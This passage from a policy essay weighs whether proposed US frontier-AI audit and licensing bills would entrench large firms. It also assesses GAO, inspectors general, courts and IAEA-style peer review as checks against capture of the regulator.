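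Sacks's charge does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not passed the plan, so policy has not moved, and people disagree about what the public interest requires. The charge is more useful as a prediction, and the bills' thresholds offer one way to test it. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives required a yearly audit from developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company at the bottom of that range would take in about $17 million a year and spend about $333 million a year on AI. If an audit cost $2 million, that would equal 12% of the company's annual revenue but only 0.6% of its annual AI spending. Spending seems the better guide, since nobody can train a frontier model on $17 million a year. The audit alone would therefore probably keep few rivals out.

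Delay could be a bigger barrier. If the government took six months to approve a model, a large company could rely on revenue from its other products, while a start-up with only one product might run out of money. Sacks's argument is therefore stronger against a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's than against audits and reports. A regulator could publish its approval times by company size to show whether newcomers were waiting longer.

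### Who should check

GAO, Congress's audit agency, looks like the best American body for a yearly check. It can see most agencies' files, and the president cannot fire its head, the comptroller general. Its report on the NRC's unused hiring powers shows what it can uncover. But it can only make recommendations, and choosing its next head has become a partisan fight. Heckman (2026), in *GOP tries to speed-walk search for GAO's next chief*, reported in November that Democrats had 24 hours to name candidates and feared another "Trump crony". The comptroller general serves for 15 years, so a poor choice could weaken GAO for a long time.

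The July FRONTIER Act would give GAO part of this job. Within a year of enactment and every year after, GAO would report to two congressional committees on the private verification organisations that assess the largest developers. It would count the licensed verifiers, judge whether they could meet demand, and look for barriers to new ones. It would also evaluate the verifiers' independence from the AI industry and recommend ways to protect it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

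GAO's report would be valuable, but it would cover only the verifiers. Nobody would have to report on the independence of the Under Secretary who licenses them, and a captured Under Secretary could license friendly verifiers. One extra sentence in the bill could add that office to the report. The July bill was still before a U.S. House committee in September. It is unclear whether Trahan's revised version keeps the report, which Hashim and colleagues do not mention in their comparison.

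GAO would also need people who understand compute accounting. It may have other AI work too, because a bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have it audit the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Congress should pay for the extra experts. Otherwise, GAO could come to rely on the regulator's explanations, much as the regulator relies on the companies'.

An inspector general works inside a department and can investigate a complaint from staff within days. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, for example, revealed the missed examination at JPMorgan. But inspectors general are more exposed to the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them. *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*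 (Newhouse, 2026) reports that many Democrats opposed a bill the House passed in June because they thought it would increase political influence over inspectors general. A Commerce Department inspector general would therefore be a useful place for staff to take complaints, but should not be the only outside check.

Courts are better at correcting strictness than leniency. A company that loses its licence can sue, and a judge will examine the regulator's reasons. A member of the public who sues because the regulator was too lenient would usually fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The threat of litigation therefore pushes a regulator toward leniency. Congress could partly correct this by setting firm duties, such as visiting every large site each year, and letting outsiders sue when the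 regulator fails to perform them.

The July bill would also have weakened some outside checks on the verifiers. It would have protected them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Developers would have published redacted copies of the verifiers' reports to the Under Secretary, but the originals would have been exempt from freedom of information requests. The bill would have let the Under Secretary order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, but it did not require a different verifier to do it.

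International peer review could bring in reviewers who are independent of the government and its companies. The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service sends senior nuclear regulators from other countries to a host agency for about two weeks. The host first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. The visitors then interview staff, watch inspections and recommend changes, and a smaller team usually returns a few years later to see what the host has done. Countries have to invite the reviewers and can ignore their advice.

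Japan's experience suggests that such visits can miss capture. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An IAEA team visited in 2007 and judged the regulator independent in practice, though it suggested making this clearer in law. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a commission set up by parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The 2007 team had mostly examined laws, procedures and what the regulator said about itself. A review team for a compute regulator should also sample closed discrepancies, read the inspectors' first drafts, and speak to the people whose findings managers overruled.
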